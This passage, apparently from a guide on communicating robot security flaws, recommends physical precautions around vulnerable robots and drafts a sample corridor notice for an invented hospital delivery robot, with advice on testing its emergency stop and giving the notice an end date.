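Anyone who shares a room with a vulnerable robot can stay out of its reach, learn how to cut its power, and leave if it behaves strangely. Those responsible for the room can also put a barrier around a robot arm, empty a kettle the robot might handle, or run a hospital robot only when the ward is quiet. These measures work against flaws in the robot's AI model as well as its radio, and they don't require anyone to understand the attack.

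A hospital that uses the Porter, the invented delivery robot, might post this notice in its corridors:

> Until 14 March, a member of staff will walk with every Porter. If a Porter comes towards you alone, move into a doorway and call the ward desk. Staff can stop it with the red button on top, which cuts power to the wheels.

The notice contains nothing that would help a burglar. The hospital should test the emergency stop button before printing the notice's last sentence, because the button may itself work by sending a software command, as on the Vision 60. The notice should also have an end date. If it stays up long after the repair, people will stop reading it and may ignore the next one.
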